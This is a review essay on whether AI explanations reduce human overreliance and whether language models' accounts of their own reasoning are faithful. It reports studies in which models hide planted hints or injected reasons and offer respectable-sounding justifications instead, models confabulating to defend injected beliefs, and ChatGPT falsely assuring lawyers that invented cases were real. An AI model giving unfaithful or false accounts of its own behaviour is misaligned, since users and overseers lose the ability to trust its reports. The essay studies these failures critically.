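Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a strategic choice. In their *effort account*, people can accept the AI's answer, work out the answer themselves or use the explanation to check it. They weigh the costs and benefits, perhaps without being aware of it, and choose what seems most worthwhile. A simple way to write this is

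*value of a strategy = chance of being right × reward − cost of the effort*

Suppose a correct answer pays 30 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer unchecked takes no effort and earns 24 cents on average. Suppose also that people who solve the task themselves or check the explanation always get the right answer, and that their effort can be measured in cents.

| | Solve it alone | Check the explanation | Accept unchecked |
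|---|---|---|---|
| Checking is as hard as solving | 30 − 10 = 20 | 30 − 10 = 20 | **24** |
| Solving is hard, checking is easy | 30 − 25 = 5 | **30 − 3 = 27** | 24 |
| Checking is as hard as solving, triple pay | **90 − 10 = 80** | **90 − 10 = 80** | 72 |

When checking an answer is as hard as solving the task, people should accept the answer with or without an explanation, so the explanation cannot reduce overreliance. When solving is hard and checking is easy, people should check the answer only if they have an explanation, and otherwise accept it. Tripling the pay makes the effort worthwhile even without an explanation. By the same arithmetic, people should check less as the AI improves. If it were right 98% of the time, accepting its answer would be worth 29.4 cents on average, and checking would not be worthwhile even if the effort were equivalent to losing only 3 cents.

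Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies in which people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They report 731 participants in total, but the figures for the individual studies (340, 340, 286, 114 and 76) add up to 1,156.

On easy mazes, people accepted an AI's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they had explanations, and the reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money. They put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations of harder mazes. Explanations therefore reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task unaided.

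The account may also explain the earlier failures. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading an argument about a law school question takes about as much effort as reading the question's own passage. They also argue that guessing the calories in each ingredient an AI lists and adding them up is about as hard as guessing the calories from a photograph of the meal.

The comments Bansal and colleagues' participants wrote afterwards are consistent with this. In the sample analysed, 42% of people with explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlights to read the reviews faster. Participants used the explanations this way even though they earned a bonus for each correct answer and, on the reviews, could earn an additional bonus only by being more accurate than the AI.

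The effort account has its own weakness, which is that it can explain either result after the fact. Researchers can say that checking was worth the effort if people did it, and that it took too much effort if they didn't. The account makes a prediction only when researchers estimate the effort before they look at the behaviour. The maze studies did this by varying the difficulty and the pay, but most other experiments did not.

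### Can the explanation settle the question?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the experiments with reviews and law school questions, propose a stricter condition in their 2023 paper *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't. A highlighted word shows what influenced the AI, but a reader who wants to know whether the review is positive still has to read it.

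The effort and verification accounts make the same prediction about mazes, where a finished route is easy to check. Their predictions differ when people want to check an answer but cannot, like the beginner at chess. A larger reward might make her look at a suggested move for longer, but she still could not use a list of the pieces the program ranked as most important to judge whether the move was good.

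| Situation | Competence account | Effort account | Verification account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation has no useful content | More wrong advice accepted | No change | No change |
| The explanation makes a hard answer easy to check | More accepted | Less accepted | Less accepted |
| The reward rises and people can check the answer | No change | Less accepted | No prediction about rewards |
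| The explanation is easy to read but cannot settle the answer | More accepted | Depends on whether people think it can | No improvement |

The maze studies are evidence against the competence account, but they can't show which of the other two is right, because a finished route is both easy to follow and conclusive. Afroogh and colleagues go further than Fok and Weld, recommending that experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of explaining them afterwards. A lender could learn from such tests how often its scoring tool is wrong, but a loan officer still wouldn't know whether the tool is wrong about the application she is reviewing.

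### Refusing advice without seeing through it

Baseless explanations did not noticeably lead people to follow wrong advice in the Eurovision experiment, where Spillner and colleagues had ChatGPT write each explanation around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. The 80 participants judged ten songs each, saw an AI's predictions, which were right half the time, and could then change their answers. When a first answer was right and the AI contradicted it, people switched to the wrong answer 7% of the time with explanations and 9% without, a difference well within chance. This suggests that people don't treat just any explanation as a sign of competence.

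The participants given explanations had not seen through them, though. No participant remarked that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI could not have derived from the information it supposedly had. Only two of the 23 people who commented on the explanations' plausibility called them implausible. Among the 31 people who answered a trust questionnaire, those given explanations reported slightly more trust. People in both groups mostly kept their first answers, so the experiment could hardly have detected a persuasive effect on behaviour.

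People changed their minds much more often in a later experiment. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The suggestion was right in 11 of 15 cases. One group saw no explanations. The others saw how much each feature had influenced the suggestion, shown as highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or a text.

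When the AI disagreed with them, people's odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high with the text explanation as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. The text did not help people without AI experience tell good advice from bad. With it, they switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, much as the competence account predicts.

But most participants had not read every explanation closely. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the incorrect option, and 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. People generally spent only about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. This fits the effort account, but it also means the missed instruction does not show how carefully people read when the AI contradicts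 them.

Some of the large difference in switching may come from a change of AI system, which further weakens the comparison between formats. Spillner and colleagues tested the highlights and the no-explanation condition in one round, then the text and the bar chart in a second round with a different AI. The second AI's explanations came from SHAP, whereas the researchers had derived the earlier ones from predictions they had chosen themselves.

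### Does expertise protect people?

In the student experiment, participants with AI experience gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 32.3% of cases, compared with 40.2% for everyone else. But the experienced participants were also slightly less willing to accept the AI's correction when their own answer was wrong.

| | AI experience | No AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 32.3% | 40.2% |
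| Switched to the AI's right answer | 47.1% | 51.0% |

General scepticism could therefore account for much of the difference. These figures also include people who saw no explanations, and Spillner and colleagues did not test the differences statistically. Experience did little to protect people from the bar charts, which misled the experienced group in 59% of cases.

Knowing about AI is also different from knowing the subject. A doctor who knows what pneumonia looks like should be more likely to notice when an AI has relied on the wrong part of an X-ray. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

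The clinicians saw predictions from a standard model for some cases and, for others, from a model with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in very old patients. Some clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
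| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance. The explanations did not protect clinicians from the biased model, but they also did not make clinicians follow it more often, contrary to what the competence account would predict. A highlighted area can reveal that a model is relying on an irrelevant part of the image. If the highlighted area is the lungs, it does not show whether the model interpreted them correctly, so the clinician still has to make the diagnosis. The study used written cases with no patient at risk, and clinicians on a ward might be more careful or have less time.

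### Trust and responsibility

The competence account depends on a claim about what people think, but most of these experiments measured only what people did. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, June 2026) measured both. In this experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw explanations based on SHAP values.

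Matschak and colleagues counted *negative consultations*, in which a person switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. These switches lower the self-reliance ratio (RSR). After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the decisions.

The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible, and people who held either of these views more strongly made more harmful switches. But among people with similar views of the AI's competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people scrutinise advice but also encourage them to leave the decision to the AI.

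The evidence that explanations themselves caused harm is weak. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which could easily occur by chance with 200 people. In the paper's statistical model, explanations had an effect of 0.192 on perceived transparency, which in turn had a total effect of 0.173 on harmful switches. The effect of explanations on harmful switches through perceived transparency was therefore only about 0.03 (0.192 × 0.173).

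The researchers also randomly assigned only the explanations, not people's views of the AI. Participants rated the AI after the task, so those who had often followed its advice may have called it competent because that helped them make sense of their own choices.

Perceived transparency had almost the same total effect on switching to right answers (0.174) as on switching to wrong ones (0.173), although Matschak and colleagues report that they did not find comparable effects for right advice. They could trace the effect through trust and responsibility more clearly for wrong advice. The similar totals suggest that people who find an AI transparent are more willing to follow it in general, which is closer to the competence account than to a special effect on wrong advice.

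### Which account fits best?

Pooled evidence gives little reason to expect a large benefit from adding the usual kinds of explanation. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. But the analysis measured overall performance, not how often people accepted wrong answers, and an average over many tasks could hide a benefit in the few where explanations make answers easy to check.

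The competence account is partly right, especially about people with little experience of AI who read a fluent text. But it is incomplete, because explanations reduced overreliance on AI in hard mazes and left clinicians about as vulnerable to a biased model as before. The effort account explains both the many experiments in which explanations made no difference and the few in which they helped, and it is the only one of the three accounts that predicts the effect of higher pay.

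It therefore fits best, but only if we add a condition from the verification account, that the explanation must contain something that can settle whether the answer is right. Otherwise, even a conscientious reader gains nothing from checking the explanation and may become more confident in a wrong answer. This is a particular risk with the justifications that chatbots write for their own answers, which are easy to read and often hard to verify.

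None of the three accounts predicted what happened with the apartments. People who saw the formula had enough information to find the error, and a one-line warning was enough to help them. They had apparently not considered checking the number of bathrooms, because they hadn't noticed anything to check. An explanation takes up attention that people could have given to the case itself. For example, a loan officer who is busy studying a chart of the applicant's score may not open the file that shows the debt was repaid.

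## Do a model's accounts of itself describe what it did, and can readers tell?

If a lender's language model recommends refusing a loan and gives "too much debt" as the reason, a loan officer could test that explanation by changing only the district on the form and running the model again. If the model now recommends approval, the district affected the recommendation and the explanation left it out. In most tests of faithfulness, researchers similarly change something, see whether the output changes, and check whether the model's account mentions what they changed.

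### Planting a hint

In the most common test, researchers add a misleading hint to a question. For example, if a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, they might ask it again, adding that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, since nothing else changed. If so, an explanation that argues for C without mentioning the professor is unfaithful, even if the argument is good.

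Some hints are harder to spot. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses one in which a black square appears next to every correct answer in a set of worked examples, then next to a wrong answer in a new question.

In an early test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that hints could change a model's answer without appearing in its step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, also often left the hint out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that, for some kinds of hint, only about 25% of the reasoning traces acknowledged it.

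These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints in 39% of cases, but *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for the same model. *Lie to Me* gives three likely reasons for the gap: its hints were more explicit, the company hosting the model may have updated it, and its judge accepted vaguer acknowledgements. Even at the higher rate, the model's reasoning omitted the hint in about a quarter of the cases where the hint had influenced the answer.

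Young's own study compared models' traces with their final answers. He gave 12 reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Young searched these responses for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked".

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
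| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A user who read only the answers would have seen a sign of the hint in about a third of these cases, compared with 88% for someone who read the traces. The models differed widely, with the hint appearing only in the trace in 20% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. Where the hint appeared also depended on the kind of hint. When models followed the professor, they mentioned this in both the trace and the answer 59% of the time, but when they used information they should not have had, they mentioned it only in the trace 63% of the time.

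The keyword search is crude because its keywords included "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", and a trace thousands of words long could easily contain one of them without referring to the hint. Young also counted a response as influenced whenever it matched the hint's wrong answer, so the total probably includes mistakes the models would have made anyway.

An answer that omits the hint isn't necessarily a false account. It may be short, and nobody asked the models what had influenced them.

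### Planting a thought

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did ask, in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They also moved the hint into the model's reasoning trace. With a downloadable model, researchers can write the beginning of the trace themselves, and the model continues as if it had written that part. Hao and colleagues call this Thought Injection.

The researchers used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein for the scientists. The planted thought told the model to leave that item out and gave a reason. Some reasons were extreme (Einstein was human, and the model hated humans), while others were plausible (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). Three models answered each request 100 times without a planted thought and 100 times with each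 kind of reason, for a total of 45,000 lists. The researchers then asked why the model hadn't mentioned Einstein.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left the item out** | | | |
| No planted thought | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Extreme reason | 73.6% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| Plausible reason | 56.4% | 92.9% | 86.1% |
| **Gave the planted reason when asked** | | | |
| Extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
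| Plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The first half of the table shows that text in the trace can change the answer. The second half shows that the models seldom gave the extreme reason for what they had done and instead offered respectable ones, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields.

The paper's headline figure, that models failed to disclose the planted reason more than 90% of the time, applies only to extreme reasons. For plausible reasons, the nondisclosure rate averaged about 60% across the three models.

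Even that may be too high. The paper describes the follow-up question as being for cases where the item had disappeared, but it reports 30,000 replies, one for every list with a planted thought. Many of those lists still included the item, so asking why it was missing made no sense. If none of the replies about lists that still included the item counted as disclosure, DeepSeek-R1 gave the plausible reason in about 63% of the cases where it had dropped the item, rather than the reported 35%. The same correction raises its figure for extreme reasons only from 5% to 7%, so the main result stands.

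Hao and colleagues write that the models "conceal" the influence. To support this, they compared Qwen3-8B's internal activity during its replies with patterns associated with sycophancy, evil and dishonesty. Sycophancy matched best, with a correlation of 0.56 at its highest across many requests. This is weak evidence of concealment without the same measurement for truthful replies, because a model politely answering "why didn't you?" might show the same pattern when its answer is true.

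The experiment is also artificial, since models rarely write that they hate humans and then act on it. It shows that a model's account of its answer can be false even when the real cause appears a few lines earlier in its own trace, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

Hint tests also depend on tricking the model, and newer models fall for the tricks less often, so there are fewer cases to study. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, as it should if it reveals how the model decides.

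The paper tests this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from real datasets about health, employment and income. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. An observer then predicts the model's answer for another patient who differs in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

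*normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)*

If the observer is right in 75% of cases without explanations and 83% with them, the explanations have removed 8 of every 25 errors, so the score is 32%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Averaged across models, the score was 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

One dilemma shows how an explanation can mislead. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. Anyone who believed this explanation would have predicted that the model would also continue straight with the men and women swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, it chose to swerve.

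Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all the observers to a wrong prediction. In the income task, these misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex or race, so they don't seem to have concealed prejudice in general.

An explanation could also help observers without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. For example, a sensible argument that a patient has heart disease may help them predict the answer of any competent model. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

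The paper takes this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Across the five families, another model's explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. A different model that saw only the question and the answer could therefore have written most of what these explanations revealed.

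### Can language models explain themselves after all?

Sarkar holds that self-generated explanations aren't explanations at all, because a model has no access to the process behind its output. The hint studies support his warning but don't fit his reason for it very well. In the Thought Injection study, the cause was an instruction in the model's "private" thinking section. This text seems to have been available to the model, since at least one reply referred to it. The models usually gave another reason anyway, which lack of access can't explain.

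On the other hand, Qwen3-235B gave the plausible planted reason 71% of the time. Sarkar could point out that the model was only reading its own trace, not observing its own processing, but a user who wants to know why Einstein is missing needs the cause and doesn't much care how the model found it.

His claim about access is also too strong. A language model computes each new word using internal results from all the earlier words, including those of its answer, so some of the processing behind an answer can still affect an explanation given in the same conversation. The small advantage of models' own explanations suggests that this sometimes makes them more accurate, although shared training could also account for that advantage.

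In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked six reasoning models for haiku and altered the models' internal states to insert a different topic from the one in the prompt. They then made the models quote the request back, and they report that all six adopted the inserted belief. The models' internal states therefore affected their reports, but the reports were wrong about a request that was in the prompt.

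A weaker version of Sarkar's position still holds. A model's account of itself contains some information about how it behaves, but nobody can tell from the account alone whether the cause it gives is the real one. The loan officer can test the explanation "too much debt" by checking whether the model would approve the same applicant with less debt.

### Do people predict the model better?

The observers in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* were language models, and people may learn less from the same kind of explanation. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both language models and people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the answer of a "robot", which was actually GPT-4. They then predicted its answer to a related question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of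 its first answer.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The volunteers became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Hong and Roth describe the gain in accuracy as modest, but with about 700 predictions in each phase, a two-point difference could easily be chance. Part of the rise in confidence may come from the order of the phases, since people usually feel surer the second time they do a task.

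Language models acting as judges gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. The figures for models and people aren't fully comparable, because the model judges could apparently decline to guess, and some of their gain may come from guessing more often. Still, the difference is large enough that a good score with model judges shouldn't count as evidence that people would benefit.

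The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question and readers spotted it. Other explanations never mentioned the condition that the second question changed, so they gave readers no basis for a prediction. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a reader inferred from this how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

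### Which sentence mattered?

A reasoning trace gives readers more material than a short justification, but to use it as an explanation, they have to see which parts led to which. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can do this.

They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written while solving 15 grade-school maths problems, all of which the models got right. To find out whether a sentence depended on an earlier one, they used a deletion test:

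1. Choose a target sentence in the trace.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and keep everything else before the target.
3. Let the model write the next sentence again, with all randomness switched off.
4. Have another language model rate how similar the new sentence is to the original.

The researchers counted the target as dependent on the deleted sentence if the meaning had clearly changed, and as independent if it had stayed nearly the same. They dropped unclear cases and found no mistakes in the 200 ratings they checked by hand.

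Eighty people then answered 50 questions. All were native English speakers, and the researchers required at least a bachelor's degree. Each question showed a trace up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants chose the one whose removal would change the target, with the beginning of the replacement sentence as a hint. The best performers earned a bonus.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a scientific background did no better than others, nor did those who used AI more often or knew about reasoning traces. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and spending longer didn't help.

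On half the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, so they weren't guessing and often agreed about how the reasoning fit together. But by the deletion test, that sentence was correct only 40% of the time. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and only 21% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance.

The deletion test has a weakness that Levy and colleagues don't discuss. When a trace contains the same fact twice, the model can lose one copy and still use the other. The test will then find that the target didn't depend on the deleted copy, and testing each copy separately could wrongly suggest that the fact didn't matter.

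This happened in a question about sheep in three cities. The target sentence multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get the number in Charleston. Most participants who agreed on an answer chose the sentence that said Charleston had four times as many sheep as Seattle. They were wrong by the deletion test, but the model may well have used that fact, which also appeared in the problem and in the sentence just before the target. The correct choice was "Seattle has 20 sheep". That fact appeared elsewhere too, so the test can still identify a sentence whose content is repeated.

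The test can also count changes that most readers wouldn't care about. In one question, the target was "Wait, is that right?" and the correct choice was the trace's opening words, "Okay, let's see." Deleting those words made the model state the total cost instead of stopping to check it. The effect is real and surprising, but someone who wants to know how the model worked out the price of 16 glasses can ignore it.

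The instructions did define the task in terms of deletion, so the answers were fair by that definition. The experiment shows convincingly that people can't predict how a model will continue when a sentence is deleted, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand which facts and calculations led to an answer. A better test of that understanding would delete or change every copy of a fact and look at the final answer, preferably on problems the model sometimes gets wrong.

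### False explanations, one at a time and side by side

Readers who can't trace a model's reasoning might still sense that its explanation is false. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, using headlines written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Ninety-nine people imagined they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help. They saw suggestions with several kinds of explanation, including some where the researchers had told the model to explain its reasoning and some where they had told it to give a deliberately false explanation.

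Participants first rated each response separately, including how much they agreed with the statement "I trust this assistant". The kind of explanation made no significant difference, and the average rating was close to 4 out of 5 for every kind. When participants then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, they placed the deliberately false explanations below the ordinary ones.

People could thus notice a difference when they had explanations to compare, but a chatbot user normally sees only one at a time.

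However, the rankings don't show that people can recognise unfaithful explanations. Sharma and colleagues compared explanations that a model had written normally with ones it had written to be false, and they acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't check whether the normal ones were faithful. The false ones may simply have sounded worse. Participants were probably judging plausibility, since they named irrelevant information and metaphors as reasons for distrust. The reasons that models gave for leaving out Einstein sounded sensible, so a reader might well have ranked them high.

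The study also measured trust only by questionnaire. It can't show whether people would have printed a headline because of a false explanation.

### Asking a chatbot whether it made something up

Sarkar quotes ChatGPT's answers to the New York lawyers about the court cases it had invented for them. When one of them asked whether a case was real, ChatGPT replied that it "is a real case" and that legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis contained it. When asked whether the other cases were fake, it replied, "No, the other cases I provided are real".

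These questions were partly about the law and partly about what ChatGPT had done. An accurate answer would have been that ChatGPT had produced text resembling case citations and had not looked anything up. The reply instead supported the earlier output, like a post-hoc justification. It also sounded like the result of a search because it named the places where a lawyer would look.

It is less certain how far the lawyers believed ChatGPT's account. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith. Their firm disagreed, and said its mistake had been "failing to believe that a piece of technology could be making up cases". People who face a penalty have an obvious reason to say that a chatbot misled them. The case therefore establishes that ChatGPT gave a false account of its own output and that the lawyers received it, but not how much it influenced what they did.

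Sarkar proposes that chatbots respond to such questions with a disclaimer that they can't explain their own behaviour, followed by arguments for and against the earlier answer. The disclaimer might have made the lawyers more careful, but the arguments wouldn't have told them whether the cases existed. They could have checked by searching for the case names in either of the databases ChatGPT had mentioned.

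## How do a chatbot's justifications change belief in its answers?

The New York lawyers had to ask ChatGPT whether its cases were real, but chatbots usually give reasons unprompted. A user who asks whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo gets a yes or no, followed by a few sentences of supporting detail. This post-hoc justification can help her if it makes her more willing to accept right answers than wrong ones.

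### Sixteen people and ChatGPT

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT over video calls in June 2024. Each person thought aloud while answering a general knowledge question, a question about health or law, and a maths problem. They could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked but could not search the web themselves.

ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13. People agreed with 33 of the right answers and nine of the wrong ones. They were about as confident in those nine wrong answers (6.15 out of 7 on average) as in the 33 right ones (5.97).

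The researchers then had everyone repeat the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT for sources or for reasons it might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, people gave the same final answer as before. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, and others because they had received more information of any kind.

Checking sources seemed to help more. Over the two rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources. One problem asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until checking the sources.

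Nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses at least partly explained how it had reached its answers, especially when the responses contained numbered steps or sources. Some who knew the technology well disagreed, and one said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". Sixteen people are too few to estimate how common either view is, and Kim and colleagues used this study mainly to choose what to test next.

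### Explanations and links, tested separately

In their main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Participants saw answers from an imaginary chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a particular answer was correct, whether or not it was.

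| | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Theta was right** | | | | |
| Accepted its answer | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question | 71% | 28% | 34% | 13% |
| **Theta was wrong** | | | | |
| Accepted its answer | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
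| Wanted to ask a follow-up question | 65% | 28% | 47% | 26% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept the chatbot Theta's answers, whether or not the answers were right or included links. For wrong answers, the increase averaged about seven percentage points. Links without an explanation made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Explanations and links both made people more confident in their own final answers, even when Theta was wrong.

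In signal detection terms, adding an explanation to a bare answer made people more lenient, moving the criterion (*c*) from −0.61 to −0.86, but raised their sensitivity (*d′*) by only 0.17, which could easily be chance. Adding links instead raised *d′* from −0.33 to 0.15 and left leniency almost unchanged. Sensitivity was negative for bare answers because people accepted more of the wrong ones than of the right ones, probably because the questions were chosen so that most people would guess wrong.

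Participants clicked on at least one link in only 26% of the cases where Theta provided them, and 189 of the 308 never clicked at all. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and most of them still accepted the wrong answer.

The links also led to real pages with mostly accurate information. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy without giving anyone a way to correct it.

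In an earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd workers check claims with the help of a language model or a search engine. People relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. The researchers concluded that explanations may not reliably replace reading the passages a search engine retrieves, especially when a lot is at stake. Each group had only 16 people, so the later experiment with Theta is stronger evidence. Most people in the Theta experiment who could have read the sources did not, which suggests a practical problem with advising people to read them.

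### Satisfied with a wrong answer

To record whether people stopped asking questions, Kim and colleagues let them either write a follow-up question for Theta or choose a statement saying they were satisfied and would not ask one.

When Theta was right, an explanation reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a question from 71% to 28%. A good explanation should do this, because a bare "no" leaves the reader wondering why. But when Theta was wrong, the share fell almost as far, from 65% to 28%, so people who saw an explanation without links were equally likely to want to ask a question whether the answer was right or wrong.

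When a wrong answer came with an explanation, 83% of people accepted it and 72% were satisfied, meaning they had nothing more to ask. At least 55% were therefore in both groups. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, only 35% were satisfied, so at most 35% were in both groups. The explanations therefore increased the share of people who accepted a wrong answer and were satisfied by at least 20 percentage points.

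This is some of the most direct evidence that explanations cause false closure, but it is incomplete. Theta never replied to the questions, so nobody knows whether a reply would have changed anyone's mind, and some people may have said they were satisfied to avoid typing. These explanations also supported wrong answers, whereas the letter to the loan applicant was true but partial. People might stop asking just as readily after an explanation like the letter, but this experiment did not test that.

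When Theta gave links, whether people wanted to ask about an answer depended more on whether it was wrong. With links and no explanation, 47% wanted to ask about a wrong answer and 34% about a right one. Adding an explanation lowered these shares to 26% and 13%, so people had fewer questions overall but still wanted to ask more often about wrong answers.

### Explanations that contradict the answer

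Three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, it wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. In another, it wrote that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

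People accepted wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 73% when there was no explanation, and 70% when the explanation contradicted itself, refuting the answer above it. The contradictions thus removed the extra persuasion that an explanation normally adds, but there is little sign that they made people more critical than they would have been with no explanation.

The contradictions in Kim and colleagues' study arose by chance in the explanations for three particular questions, so people might have found those answers less believable anyway. However, 19 participants wrote that they had rejected answers because Theta contradicted itself, and Kim and colleagues report that inconsistencies also reduced overreliance in Si's experiment.

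This protection works only when the error is visible in the explanation itself. Anyone who can divide 213 by 430 can catch the mistake about Brazil without knowing any geography. If ChatGPT had also invented a smaller population for the continent, the explanation would have been consistent, and readers couldn't have caught the mistake from the explanation alone.

### Longer and surer

Acceptance is a yes-or-no measure, and people may accept an answer they only half believe. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which users don't normally see. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so when it answers a multiple-choice question with "C", researchers can compare the probability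 it gave "C" with those it gave the other letters. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and read off the probability of "true".

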